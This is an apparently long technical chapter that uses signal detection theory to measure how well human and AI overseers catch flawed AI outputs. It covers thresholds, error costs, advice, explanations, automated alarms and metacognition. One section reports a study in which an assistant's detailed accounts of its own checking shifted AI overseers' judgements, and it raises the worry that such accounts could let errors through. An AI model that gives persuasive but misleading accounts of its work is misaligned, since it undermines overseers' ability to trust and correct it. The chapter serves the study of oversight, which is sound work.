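This needs no z values, so it still works when someone raises no false alarms. But many different curves pass through any one point, and a formula that gives the area from that point has to assume one of them. Swets argues that every index for this kind of data assumes a model and implies a shape for the ROC, which researchers can compare with the shapes they observe. Even plain accuracy implies a set of straight lines. In the 100-output test, overseer B catches six more errors than A but also raises six more false alarms, so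 they have the same accuracy and lie on the same line.

The even-handed reviewer has an A′ of 0.90 and the suspicious reviewer has 0.86, although both have a d′ of 2.0. If the equal-width model is right, this gap reflects a difference in caution, not ability. However, Stanislaw and Todorov cite a suggestion that A′ may estimate sensitivity better than d′ when the curves have different widths. Collecting ratings deals with that case more directly, because the tester can use them to estimate the widths.

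### The best threshold

The best value of c depends on the job. To choose it, someone has to decide how bad each kind of mistake is and estimate how often outputs are flawed.

For an output that gives the impression x, rejecting is the better choice when:

P(flawed | x) × cost of a miss > P(sound | x) × cost of a false alarm

P(flawed | x) is the probability that an output giving this impression is flawed. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a flaw after seeing the output are the odds beforehand multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the height of the flawed curve at x divided by the height of the sound curve there. The overseer should therefore reject when the likelihood ratio is greater than:

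β* = [P(sound)/P(flawed)] × [cost of a false alarm/cost of a miss]

With bell curves of equal width, the likelihood ratio at a distance c from the halfway point is e^(d′c). Setting this equal to β* and taking logarithms gives the best threshold:

c* = ln β*/d′

*Stimulus uncertainty and relative reward rates determine adaptive responding in perceptual decision-making* describes the same kind of solution graphically. If you scale each curve by how common its category is and by what is at stake, the best threshold is where the scaled curves cross.

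"Cost" here means the full difference between getting a case wrong and getting it right, so the cost of a miss includes the lost benefit of catching the flaw. In an example from a National Academies appendix, screening for a slow-growing cancer adds half a year of survival when it detects the cancer early, and a false positive carries a risk equivalent to losing 0.05 years, so the cost of a miss is ten times that of a false alarm.

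The table applies that ratio to an overseer with A's d′ of 1.645, and then changes one thing at a time.

| Prevalence of flaws | d′ | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | c* | Flawed outputs missed | Sound outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.645 | 10 | −0.56 | 8% | 40% |
| 2% | 1.645 | 10 | +0.97 | 56% | 4% |
| 2% | 3.0 | 10 | +0.53 | 17% | 2% |
| 2% | 1.645 | 100 | −0.43 | 10% | 35% |

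β* is 4 × 1/10, or 0.4, in the first row and 49 × 1/10, or 4.9, in the second. The ideal overseer misses 8% of flaws in the first case and 56% in the second, even though their ability and how much they care about misses are the same. In both cases they reject an output whenever the chance that it is flawed is above 1 in 11. When flaws are rare, most outputs that look somewhat suspicious are sound, so an output has to look much worse before the chance of a flaw gets that high.

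So the organisation's own priorities could require the high miss rates for rare errors described earlier, and those rates alone don't show that anyone was careless. Suppose a manager sees that 56% of flaws are getting through and tells the overseer to be more vigilant, so the overseer goes back to the threshold from the first row. Out of every 1,000 outputs, they now miss about 2 flaws instead of 11, but they reject 387 sound outputs instead of 36. That is about 37 extra false alarms for each extra flaw caught, when a miss is only ten times as bad as a false alarm. Asking for vigilance would be worthwhile if it made the overseer examine more of each output and so raised d′, but becoming more suspicious without examining more makes things worse.

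Better detection helps much more, as the third row shows, but it can require much more evidence. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) models d′ as growing with the square root of the total evidence, so doubling d′ takes four times as much evidence. In an example from O'Brien and Feldman, four independent gauges with a d′ of 0.649 each have a combined d′ of 1.298, only twice that of one gauge. They add that people in practice often fall short of such predictions.

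The other remedy is to change how much harm each kind of error does. The best threshold depends only on the ratio of the two harms, so making false alarms ten times less harmful has the same effect on it as making misses ten times worse. An organisation could make false alarms less harmful by sending suspicious outputs for a quick second check instead of discarding them. Stanislaw and Todorov describe a similar approach in radiology. After it was found that radiologists disagreed partly because they used different thresholds, they were told to read all the images with a lenient threshold for calling something abnormal, and then to reread the positive ones with a strict threshold.

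### Deciding what mistakes cost

The cost ratio is usually the hardest input to β* to set. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) describes a choice between two thresholds for breast cancer. Acting on any probability of cancer above 5% catches 80 of every 100 cancers and wrongly flags 20 of every 100 women without cancer. Acting above 2% catches 95 and wrongly flags 50. The two have almost the same d′ (1.68 and 1.64), so expertise in reading mammograms can't determine which is better. By the rule above, a 5% threshold makes sense if missing a cancer is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and a 2% threshold if it is 49 times as bad.

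A manager can also work backwards from an overseer's threshold to estimate how bad the overseer is treating a miss as being, compared with a false alarm. With a fifth of outputs flawed, A's uncorrected threshold would be best if misses and false alarms were about equally bad, and B's would be best if a miss were about three times as bad. If the organisation thinks a miss is ten times as bad, both overseers are too reluctant to reject, and the best values of c would be −0.56 for A and −0.46 for B. With 20 flawed outputs the estimated ratios are very imprecise, but they can start a useful conversation about what the overseers think they are supposed to prevent.

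Costs also vary from case to case. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, point out that averaging the best thresholds for different costs doesn't give the best threshold for the average cost. Suppose half of misses have the cost of 2 false alarms, the other half have the cost of 18, and the overseer can't tell which are which. At 20% prevalence and a d′ of 1.645, the best c is −0.56, calculated from the average cost of 10. Averaging the best thresholds for the two kinds of miss would give −0.25, which is too lenient towards the AI.

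If people can't agree on the costs, an organisation can set a limit on false alarms and ask for as many hits as possible within it. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* takes this approach. With a false-alarm limit of 5% and a d′ of 1.645, an overseer can catch at most half of the flaws, as A did.

### What strains the model

Items in a real test differ in difficulty. Suppose half of the flaws are obvious, with a d′ of 3, and half are subtle, with a d′ of 0.5. An overseer with a 5% false-alarm rate will catch 91% of the obvious flaws and 13% of the subtle ones. Combining them gives a d′ of 1.69, which is accurate for neither kind. If the subtle flaws are the dangerous ones, the combined figure overstates the overseer's ability to detect the flaws that matter most.

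Testers can report results separately for each kind of flaw, or put difficulty into the model. *Functions for traditional and multilevel approaches to signal detection theory* notes that the standard model is equivalent to a probit regression, a method for predicting yes-or-no answers. In this case the regression is:

z(probability of rejecting) = −c + d′X

X is +½ for a flawed output and −½ for a sound one. Further terms can represent anything that varies between items, such as flaw type or document length.

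The d′ for whole documents depends on their length and how many errors they contain, as well as on the overseer. If an overseer has an independent 50% chance of spotting each error, they will reject 50% of outputs with one error and 88% of outputs with three. Length affects false alarms in the same way. Someone who wrongly objects to 1% of sound statements will reject 26% of flawless documents with 30 statements.

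Scoring each statement separately avoids this, but the verdicts are no longer independent, because one misunderstanding can affect every verdict on a page. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* notes that test theory treats questions about a shared case as a single unit. Thirty statements from one brief give less information than thirty from thirty briefs, and a confidence interval that ignores this dependence will be too narrow.

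The signal detection model fits worst when the review is open-ended. A scientist who reads an AI system's research plan can object to anything in the plan or missing from it. There is no fixed number of mistaken objections the scientist could make, so the false-alarm rate has no denominator and the tester can't compute d′. The tester can still count the mistaken objections per plan. To get a d′, the tester has to ask for one verdict on the whole plan or supply a fixed list of claims to judge, but with a fixed list the scientist no longer has to work out where to look.

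## What changes detection and what only changes the threshold

An organisation can choose whether the AI's recommendation appears first, what explanation comes with it, and whether a second tool flags suspicious outputs. Several experiments have measured whether choices like these affect d′, c or both.

### Seeing a recommendation before deciding

For *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Michaela Benk and Tim Miller showed 290 people in the UK sets of 16 words, some of them red herrings, and asked whether a particular theme was present in each set. One group worked without AI. Three groups saw a recommendation from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. One of these groups saw the recommendation alone, one with an explanation, and one with tools for exploring other interpretations. The fifth group could explore the evidence but got no recommendation.

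A hit in this study meant spotting a theme that was there, so a lower c means people were readier to say "present". c doesn't measure how readily they rejected the AI's answer, because the AI could recommend either "present" or "absent".

Compared with the group that had no AI, c was lower by 0.19 with a recommendation alone, 0.21 with a recommendation and tools, and 0.34 with a recommendation and an explanation. For the group that explored without a recommendation, the difference was 0.09 and not statistically significant. Neither d′ nor overall accuracy differed significantly between the groups. For someone with a d′ of 2, lowering c by 0.34 from the study's baseline of 1.16 would raise the share of real themes they spot from 44% to 57%, and the share of absent themes they report from 1.5% to 3.4%.

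This shift, which Benk and Miller call a hidden bias, may have been an improvement. A c of 1.16 means people were very reluctant to report a theme. The recommendations moved c towards 0, which would be the best value if half of the puzzles contained the theme and both errors were equally bad.

People who knew more about this kind of puzzle had a higher d′, but their knowledge didn't predict c. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are just as susceptible to the shift as novices. This goes a little further than the result, because experts and novices could have the same average c and still respond differently to a recommendation. The participants were members of the public, so "expert" here means someone good at word puzzles.

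Each person did only ten trials with feedback and then ten without. If half of the trials contained a theme, the standard error of one person's d′ over ten trials would be about 0.8. Averaging over nearly 60 people per group reduces this error, but the standard error for the differences in c was still 0.06. The standard error for the differences in d′ was probably at least twice that, so the study could easily have missed a real change of 0.2 in d′.

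### Getting advice after forming a view

When people already have their own answer, they tend to keep it. In *Beyond AI advice*, Julian Berger and colleagues analysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions about skin lesions, deepfakes, hotel reviews and other material. The AI systems were right 77% of the time on average. People's own answers differed from the AI's in about a third of cases. In those cases, they rejected 80% of the wrong advice but also 66% of the right advice.

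If rejecting wrong advice counts as a hit, these averages give a d′ of 0.43 and a c of −0.63 (c is positive under the paper's own convention). So when advice contradicted them, people could barely tell whether it was good or bad, and they leaned strongly towards rejecting it.

Berger and colleagues built a model of how accurate such a person will be. Let p be the share of cases the person gets right alone and q the share that the AI gets right. H is the chance of rejecting wrong advice and F the chance of rejecting right advice, in both cases when the two disagree. If the person and the AI make errors independently, and nobody changes their mind after agreeing with the AI, then:

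accuracy = pq + p(1 − q)H + (1 − p)q(1 − F)

The first term covers cases where the person and the AI are both right. The second covers cases where the AI is wrong and the person keeps their own correct answer, and the third covers cases where the person is wrong and switches to the AI's correct answer. Someone who is right 70% of the time alone, and who responds to advice from a 77%-accurate AI as these people did, would be right 75% of the time, compared with 77% if they always copied the AI.

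Berger and colleagues propose hiding the AI's answer. A person and the AI judge each case separately, and if they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. In all ten datasets, this was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by 4.5 percentage points overall. The method needs a second person in 20% to 49% of cases.

The paper gives two reasons for the improvement: people who receive advice can't tell right advice from wrong well enough, and they don't follow it often enough. The averages mostly support the second reason. Tiebreakers went against the AI in 47% of the cases where it was wrong and 29% of those where it was right, which gives a d′ of 0.48 and a c of +0.31. Their d′ was hardly higher than that of people who received advice (0.43), but they sided with the AI more often, and the AI was right in about 62% of disagreements. Tiebreakers were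 right in 62% of disagreements, compared with 52% for people who received advice. With the best threshold, the people who received advice could have reached 63% with the same d′.

Whether shifting the threshold would be enough depends on the task. For the hotel reviews, where the AI was right 87% of the time and people alone only 51%, Berger and colleagues calculate that people could have matched the tiebreaker method by accepting the AI's advice more often. For book reviews, people's thresholds were already close to neutral, and only a large increase in d′ would have closed the gap.

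Four of the datasets included explanations with the advice, in 16 versions that ranged from highlighted words to similar examples. Neither d′ nor c showed a clear pattern across these versions.

### Longer accounts of checking

AI agents often deliver their work with an account of how they checked it, and a thorough-looking account might persuade an overseer to let errors through. Zihan Chen and colleagues tested this in *Beyond Accuracy*. Their overseers were two Claude Opus models from Anthropic and three open-weight models from Google, Alibaba and MiniMax.

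In each of 19 tasks, an assistant recommended a restaurant that was supposed to meet several criteria, such as low prices, good food and good service. The recommendation was either right or broke exactly one criterion. The overseer saw the candidate restaurants and some review excerpts, one of which always exposed the error. The assistant's account of its work came in four versions:

- no account at all
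- a four-step summary
- a walkthrough of every criterion
- the same walkthrough plus a claim to have rechecked one criterion, which for a wrong recommendation was the one it broke

Each model judged every combination three times, which produced 4,551 usable judgements. A hit was the rejection of a wrong recommendation.

The overseers caught nearly every bad recommendation. Their hit rate was 99.3% with no account and 100% with the longest one, and in 98% of hits they named the criterion that the restaurant broke. But three of the five models became much more likely to reject good recommendations.

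| Overseer | False alarms, no account | False alarms, longest account |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% | 96% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 53% | 75% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 58% |
| The two Claude Opus models | 22% and 26% | 30% and 37% |

Length alone doesn't seem to explain this, because false alarms rose most between the summary and the walkthrough and then levelled off, even though the last version was longer. Going from no account to the walkthrough reduced misses from 1.4% to zero but raised false alarms from 39% to 60%. If half of the recommendations are wrong, the walkthrough is worthwhile only when a miss is at least 15 times as bad as a false alarm.

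Chen and colleagues conclude that the accounts changed the threshold (c) but not sensitivity (d′). Averaged over the models, d′ stayed between about 2.3 and 2.7. But the conclusion doesn't follow for the most affected model, because its hit rate was already at the ceiling.

Qwen3 judged 57 wrong recommendations at each level of detail, and its reported c values imply that it rejected all of them both with no account and with the longest one. The log-linear correction changes 57 out of 57 to 57.5 out of 58, which gives a z-score of 2.38 however good the model really is. The calculated d′ in these two conditions therefore depends only on the false-alarm rate, and it falls from about 2.2 with no account to about 0.7 with the longest one.

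This could be a real loss of ability or only a change of threshold. If d′ had stayed at 2.2, the true hit rate would have risen from about 99.1% to 99.995%, and 57 trials are too few to detect that difference. A test can separate the two explanations only if its errors are difficult enough for the overseer to miss some.

Hidden errors would also be a fairer test of the original worry. In these tasks, the overseer only had to read a review already on the page. At work, the evidence may be in a file that nobody has opened, and being told that someone has already checked it gives the overseer a reason not to open it. The AI reviewer in Lijo's experiment, described earlier, checked fewer figures when it believed that the drafter rarely made mistakes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test hidden errors.

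In half of the trials, each review excerpt had a label naming the restaurant it described. Without the label, a complaint about an $80 meal could refer to any of the candidate restaurants. Labels cut the odds of a false alarm by about two thirds, while hit rates stayed near 100%. Overseers explained about 60% of their false alarms in unlabelled trials by saying they couldn't tell which restaurant a review was about, but they never gave this reason in labelled trials.

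Chen and colleagues describe the effect of labels as a change in the threshold, c. But a label seems more like evidence, since it tells the overseer something they couldn't otherwise know. Fewer false alarms at the same hit rate would also fit a higher d′, though with the hit rate at ceiling, a change of threshold could have produced the same result. Some of the false alarms without labels were arguably sensible, because the instructions told overseers to verify claims they had no way to check.

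Even with labels, the same three models raised more false alarms when the account was more detailed. Qwen3's rate rose from 25% to 65%. In about half of the remaining false alarms, the overseer objected that the reviews did not confirm a particular criterion. A detailed account contains more claims, and these models tended to treat unproven claims as false. Qwen3 was about as confident when it wrongly rejected a recommendation (94.4 out of 100 on average) as when it correctly accepted one (94.9).

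The experiment covers only one kind of task, and the two models that barely changed come from the same company, so it can't show what makes an overseer resistant. It also didn't test people, who might skim a long account instead of looking for unproven claims in it.

### Telling people to be sceptical

Chatbots often display a warning that their answers may be wrong. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested a similar warning on 131 people in four experiments, two in a laboratory and two online. Participants sorted either abstract shapes into two types or pictures into real and fake. They did this first without help, then in a later session with advice that supposedly came from an AI system. The advice was right about 90% of the time at first, then 75%, 60% and 45%, and then 90% again.

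One group heard that the AI was very good at the task but could make some errors, and that they should use it. The other group heard the same, and also that human intuition is a useful guide to the AI's errors and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI.

In this study d′ measures how well people told the two types of image apart, not how well they detected bad advice. Advice raised it from 0.95 to 1.83 on average. The gain was 0.89 with the neutral instruction and 0.85 with the sceptical one. Peters and Scharlau also counted how often people's answers matched the advice, and those counts can be converted into hits and false alarms:

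| Instruction | Wrong advice rejected (hits) | Right advice rejected (false alarms) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 54.0% | 14.1% | 1.17 | 0.49 |
| Sceptical | 55.8% | 14.9% | 1.19 | 0.45 |

These figures are rough because they pool all participants, but they are almost identical for the two groups. If the warning did anything, it made people very slightly more willing to reject both kinds of advice.

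People noticed when the advice got worse. They reported less trust and more distrust, and neither returned to its earlier level when the advice improved. But their performance recovered, with d′ falling from about 2.0 to 1.3 or 1.4 during the bad phase and then returning to 2.0. So a survey of how much overseers trust an AI system may be a poor guide to how they use it.

The experiment compared a mild warning with a stronger one, since both groups knew that the AI made errors. Participants also got their instructions only once, before they started. Peters and Scharlau cite another experiment in which a disclaimer that stayed on the screen did reduce over-reliance.

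### Making the evidence easier to find

A general warning contains no information about which outputs are wrong, but a better display can help overseers identify them. In *Meet Your New Colle(AI)gue*, Braun, Greve and colleagues (2022) asked 187 people, mostly students, to check details that an AI system had supposedly extracted from five CVs. The details contained 5 errors in total for some participants and 20 for others.

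Some groups saw coloured lines connecting each detail to its source in the CV, along with a score for how certain the AI was. They found 93% of the errors, compared with 88% for people without these aids. Other groups saw the details a few at a time instead of all at once. This had no significant effect overall, but it seemed to help when errors were rare, with people finding 91% of them instead of 84%.

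Braun and colleagues did not measure false alarms, so the coloured lines may have raised d′ or only made people readier to object. Low certainty scores appeared only beside wrong details, so participants could have found the errors by looking for low scores without reading the CV.

People also found more of the errors when the AI was less accurate (94% against 88%). This resembles the prevalence effect, which mostly changes c. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* (2023), which reports two later experiments by the same team, found that both the information people got before the task and the display design during it significantly affected how well they detected errors.

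### Adding an automated warning

Overseers can also get help from a second detector, such as a program that scans AI-written code for bugs. Signal detection theory gives a benchmark for how well the two could do together. If the tool reports how suspicious each output looks on a graded scale, and its impressions are independent of the overseer's, the best possible combined d′ is:

d′ together = √(d′ overseer² + d′ tool²)

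An overseer with a d′ of 2 and a tool with a d′ of 3 could together reach a d′ of 3.6 by averaging the overseer's impression with the tool's score, giving the tool's score more weight because the tool is the better detector.

Many tools give only a yes-or-no alarm. The usual account of how people use one is the *contingent criterion model*, which Robinson and Sorkin proposed in 1985. The overseer has two thresholds, a lower one (c₊) for outputs that set off the alarm and a higher one (c₋) for those that don't. The best values come from the same formula as before, ln β*/d′, except that the prevalence of flaws is now the prevalence among outputs with an alarm or among outputs without one. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* gives the resulting hit rate:

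H = Φ(d′/2 − c₊) × H(tool) + Φ(d′/2 − c₋) × [1 − H(tool)]

The first part covers flawed outputs that set off the alarm, and the second covers those the tool missed. The false-alarm rate uses −d′/2 instead of d′/2 and the tool's false-alarm rate instead of its hit rate.

Suppose 2% of outputs are flawed and a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm. The overseer's d′ is 2. The tool's d′ is 3, and it catches 93% of flaws and wrongly flags 7% of sound outputs. Because flaws are rare, only 22% of the outputs it flags are flawed.

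| | Best c | Flaws missed | Sound outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer alone | 0.79 | 42% | 3.6% |
| Overseer with tool | −0.52 after an alarm, 2.11 otherwise | 12% | 2.2% |

Moving the threshold c by the same amount for every output only trades misses for false alarms, or the reverse. When c moves in response to an informative alarm from a tool, the overseer is using extra evidence, so the d′ of the overseer and tool together goes up. Both kinds of error then fall, although the overseer is no better at judging code than before.

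Real people get much less out of such tools. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) reports three experiments in which students judged whether a speckled image was mostly orange or mostly blue. An automated aid gave its answer first. The students knew that the aid was right 93% of the time, and they learned after every trial whether their own answer was right.

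| Way of deciding | Approximate d′ |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 2.0 |
| Person with the aid, as observed | 2.6 |
| Copying the aid every time | 3.0 |
| Best two thresholds with a yes-or-no aid | 3.3 |
| Best use of a graded aid | 3.6 |

The aid helped, but people would have done even better by copying its answers. In two of the experiments the aid also showed a number for the strength of its evidence, but this made no detectable difference, and neither did awarding points for correct answers. People changed their thresholds in the right direction depending on the aid's answer, but only about half as far as they should have. Bartlett and McCarley compared several simple strategies with the results, and none matched people on both d′ and threshold.

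The shortfall in performance may grow as aids improve. Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Leaving money on the table*, varied the reliability of the aid and the difficulty of the task in a study of 127 people. Performance fell furthest below the optimum when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, which is when people should rely on the aid most.

It isn't clear how well this carries over to reviewing AI work. Someone judging coloured dots knows nothing that the aid doesn't, while a programmer may know what the code is for. Overseers can also rely too much on an AI system, as the readers in the fetal ultrasound study did. The benchmark also assumes that the person and the tool don't tend to be misled by the same outputs. If their impressions have a correlation of 0.5, the best combined d′ in the example falls from 3.6 to about 3.1, hardly better than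 the tool alone. An AI checker that resembles the system it is checking might share its blind spots, so a less accurate but more independent checker could be more useful.

### Which changes move which quantity

| Change | Effect on d′ | Effect on c | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing a recommendation first | None detected | Readier to report a theme | Few trials, and the task was not finding AI errors |
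| Longer accounts of checking, for AI overseers | Unclear | Readier to reject, in three of five models | Nearly every error was caught |
| Using an independent tiebreaker instead of giving advice | Little difference | Readier to side with the AI | Averages over very different tasks |
| A sceptical instruction at the start | None detected | Almost none | Both groups knew the AI made errors |
| Labels or lines linking evidence to its source | Probably higher | Unclear | Hits near the ceiling, or false alarms not measured |
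| An automated alarm | Higher for person and tool together | Moves with each alarm | Coloured dots |

The changes most likely to raise d′ give the overseer more evidence about the particular output, or make the evidence easier to use. A general instruction to be careful provides no such evidence. It could still help if it made people look harder, but Peters and Scharlau's results show little sign of that.

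Showing that something changed the threshold (c) is easier than showing that it left detection (d′) unchanged. Tests measure d′ less precisely than c, and they can hardly measure it at all when overseers catch nearly every error. The conclusion that only the threshold moved is therefore often a reasonable guess that the data haven't established.

Changing the threshold can be worth doing when d′ is reasonably high, but when d′ is very low, having the overseer decide at all adds little. In the disagreements that Berger and colleagues analysed, someone who always followed the AI would have been right 62% of the time, compared with 63% for a person with a d′ of 0.43 and the best possible threshold.

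## Measuring whether overseers know when they are wrong

An overseer who rates their confidence after each verdict is doing two tasks. The *type 1 task* is accepting or rejecting the output, and the *type 2 task* is judging whether that verdict was right. The measures d′ and c describe the type 1 task. For the type 2 task, the tester sorts the same items by whether the overseer judged them correctly, rather than by whether the output was flawed.

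### The type 2 ROC curve

Suppose an overseer reviews 100 outputs, gets 80 of them right, and marks each verdict as high or low confidence:

| | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Right verdict** | 60 | 20 |
| **Wrong verdict** | 8 | 12 |

The type 2 hit rate is the share of right verdicts that got high confidence, 60/80 or 0.75. The type 2 false-alarm rate is the share of wrong verdicts that got high confidence, 8/20 or 0.40. These are easy to confuse with ordinary (type 1) hits and false alarms. For example, an overseer who confidently accepts a flawed output makes a miss in the type 1 task and a false alarm in the type 2 task.

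Plotting the two rates against each other gives one point on a *type 2 ROC curve*. Joining that point to the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1) with straight lines gives an area of ½(1 + 0.75 − 0.40), about 0.68. This is the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. As with the ordinary ROC curve, an area of 0.5 is no better than chance. A finer rating scale gives more points on the curve.

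In this example, a second reader who rechecks the 32 low-confidence verdicts will find 12 of the 20 errors. Rechecking 32 verdicts at random would find about six.

Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, advise against using a simple correlation between confidence and accuracy, because it also depends on how confident someone is in general. A person who rates nearly everything as low confidence will get a poor correlation even if their self-knowledge is good.

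Putting the two type 2 rates into the d′ formula doesn't work either. It would give 0.93 here, but it assumes that the evidence behind right verdicts and the evidence behind wrong ones each follow a bell curve. That can't be true if the impressions of flawed and sound outputs follow bell curves. Right rejections come only from the part of the flawed curve above the threshold, and wrong rejections only from the part of the sound curve above it, so neither group follows a full bell curve.

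### Why better overseers seem to have more insight

A serious drawback of the type 2 area is that it depends on how good the overseer is at the type 1 task. An overseer who can't tell flawed work from sound work at all will have an area of 0.5, however self-aware they are, because their right verdicts are lucky guesses and nothing distinguishes a lucky guess from an unlucky one at the time. As d′ grows, right verdicts increasingly come from impressions far from the threshold, while wrong ones still tend to come from impressions near it, so the two become easier to tell apart.

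The table shows the area for an ideal overseer, whose confidence depends only on how far the impression is from the threshold. The table assumes that half of the outputs are flawed, c is 0 and the confidence scale is very fine.

| d′ | Accuracy | Type 2 area |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.90 |

All three overseers use everything they know when they rate their confidence, so none has more insight than the others. *The neural basis of metacognitive ability* (Fleming and Dolan, 2012) plots the same prediction as a family of curves.

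Real data follow the prediction closely. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) compared easier and harder versions of the same perceptual tasks in three datasets. The area was higher for the easier versions by about 2.3 standard deviations on average, a very large effect.

So if a new display makes errors easier to see, the area will probably go up even if overseers are no better at knowing when they are wrong. Comparisons between tasks have the same problem. *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?* warns that uncorrected measures can produce spurious correlations. A reviewer might seem good at knowing when they are wrong about both code and contracts only because they are good at reviewing both.

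### Meta-d′, step by step

Maniscalco and Lau (2012), in *A signal detection theoretic approach for estimating metacognitive sensitivity from confidence ratings*, proposed a way to take type 1 performance into account. Their measure, *meta-d′*, is the d′ an ideal overseer would need to produce the real overseer's confidence ratings. Meta-d′ and d′ have the same units, so they are directly comparable.

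Maniscalco and Lau (2014), in *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data*, give the full procedure:

1. Calculate d′ and c from the verdicts in the usual way.
2. Count how often the overseer used each confidence rating for hits, false alarms, misses and correct acceptances.
3. Pick a trial value of d′ and work out how often an ideal overseer with that d′ would use each rating in each of the four cases.
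4. Adjust the trial value, and the lines that separate the confidence ratings, until the predictions fit the counts as well as possible. The trial value that fits best is meta-d′.
5. Divide meta-d′ by d′ to get the *M-ratio*.

For step 3, suppose the ideal overseer rejects an output when its impression is above c, and does so with high confidence when it is above a stricter line h. Measuring both from the halfway point between the curves, the rates among rejections are:

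type 2 hit rate = Φ(d′/2 − h)/Φ(d′/2 − c)

type 2 false-alarm rate = Φ(−d′/2 − h)/Φ(−d′/2 − c)

The first formula divides the share of flawed outputs rejected with high confidence by the share rejected at any confidence level. The second does the same for sound outputs. Acceptances have mirror-image formulas, with their own confidence line on the other side of c.

The trial overseer also needs a threshold for the verdict. Maniscalco and Lau keep the ratio c/d′ the same as in the real data. If they kept c the same instead, a trial overseer with a much lower d′ would be far more reluctant to reject. For example, a c of 1 is between the halfway point and the centre of the flawed curve when d′ is 3, but well beyond that centre when d′ is 1.

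With several confidence ratings, no value of meta-d′ will fit all of the counts exactly, so the standard method chooses the values that make the observed counts most probable. Maniscalco's *Type 2 signal detection theory analysis using meta-d'* provides free MATLAB and Python code for this.

We can calculate the M-ratio for the example above if we assume that half of the 100 outputs were flawed, and that the overseer was equally accurate on flawed and sound outputs and used the confidence ratings in the same way for both. Then c is 0 and d′ is 2 × z(0.80), or 1.68. An ideal overseer with that d′ who gave high confidence to 75% of right verdicts would give it to 38% of wrong ones. The overseer in the example gave it to 40%. To match 75% and 40%, an ideal overseer would need a d′ of 1.61, so the M-ratio is 1.61/1.68, or 0.96.

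This overseer's confidence is almost as informative as their d′ allows, even though an area of 0.68 looked mediocre. Coaching them to be more self-aware would therefore do little to help the second reader find more of the errors. Improving their d′, or asking them for finer ratings than high and low, would help more.

### Reading an M-ratio

An M-ratio of 1 means that an overseer's confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones as well as an ideal overseer's would with the same d′. An M-ratio of 0.6 means that it separates them only as well as an ideal overseer's would with 60% of that d′, so an overseer with a d′ of 2 and an M-ratio of 0.6 has a meta-d′ of 1.2.

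Fleming and Lau describe an M-ratio (meta-d′ divided by d′) below 1 as a loss of evidence between the decision and the confidence rating. Maniscalco and Lau simulated this loss in an observer with a d′ of 2. The observer judged confidence from a copy of its impression with extra noise added, as large as the noise already in the impression. Its meta-d′ was 1.07, so its M-ratio was just over 0.5.

Meta-d′ can also fall without any loss of evidence, because a reviewer's standard for "high" confidence may drift over the day. The M-ratio can't distinguish this drift from noise. Rahnev advises against assuming that a ratio below 1 means lost information or that one above 1 means extra information.

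Ratios above 1 can arise when people rate their confidence using information they didn't use for the verdict. A programmer might merge a change and then remember that similar code failed last month. *HMeta-d* (Fleming, 2017) lists hunches, further processing of the evidence, and knowledge of other influences on one's performance as possible sources. For example, a reviewer who knows they are weak on database code can sensibly lower their confidence when reviewing it.

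A mixture of easy and hard items can also push the M-ratio above 1. *The future of metacognition research* (Katyal and Fleming, 2024) includes this among the measure's known faults. For example, suppose an overseer reviews 50 easy outputs and gets 49 right, then reviews 50 hard ones and gets 31 right. They give high confidence to every easy item and low confidence to every hard one. Within each set, their confidence never varies, so it can't separate right verdicts from wrong ones. But over all 100 items, they give high confidence to 49 of the 80 right verdicts and 1 of the 20 wrong ones. The type 2 area is 0.78 and, if half of the outputs were flawed and c was 0, the M-ratio is about 1.7.

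This matters for AI oversight because real outputs vary in difficulty. The overseer in the example does know something useful, since the hard items are the ones to recheck. But the organisation could have sent all long or complicated outputs to a second reader without asking anyone how confident they were. To find out what confidence adds, the tester should analyse items of similar difficulty together.

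The M-ratio shows how much of an overseer's evidence reaches their confidence rating, and a low value suggests room for improvement. People can also misread it as a score for how useful someone's confidence is. One overseer might have a d′ of 1 and an M-ratio of 1, and another a d′ of 2 and an M-ratio of 0.6. The second has the lower ratio but the higher meta-d′ (1.2 against 1.0), so their confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones better, and their verdicts are also better.

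### Confidence in rejections and in acceptances

Maniscalco and Lau also fit meta-d′ separately to each kind of verdict. For an overseer, acceptances are often the more important kind. Somebody may recheck a rejected output anyway, but an accepted one is released, and the overseer's low confidence may be the only reason anyone looks again for a missed flaw.

However, a difference between the two is hard to interpret. A flawed curve that is wider than the sound one, as it may well be for AI outputs, can by itself make confidence look more informative for one kind of verdict. Maniscalco and Lau simulated both situations and found that each model could fit data generated by the other. This also weakens the earlier check for unequal widths, because the way people rate their confidence can be enough to make the slope of the fitted line differ from 1.

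Maniscalco recommends assuming equal widths unless the tester can estimate them without confidence ratings, for example by varying the share of flawed items or the payoffs. The separate estimates are still useful in practice, because if wrong acceptances rarely come with low confidence, the second reader will miss them whatever the cause.

### Fitting a whole group at once

Suppose 20 overseers give 60 verdicts each. Fitting each person separately would produce 20 very noisy M-ratios, and a plain average would give unreliable estimates as much weight as reliable ones.

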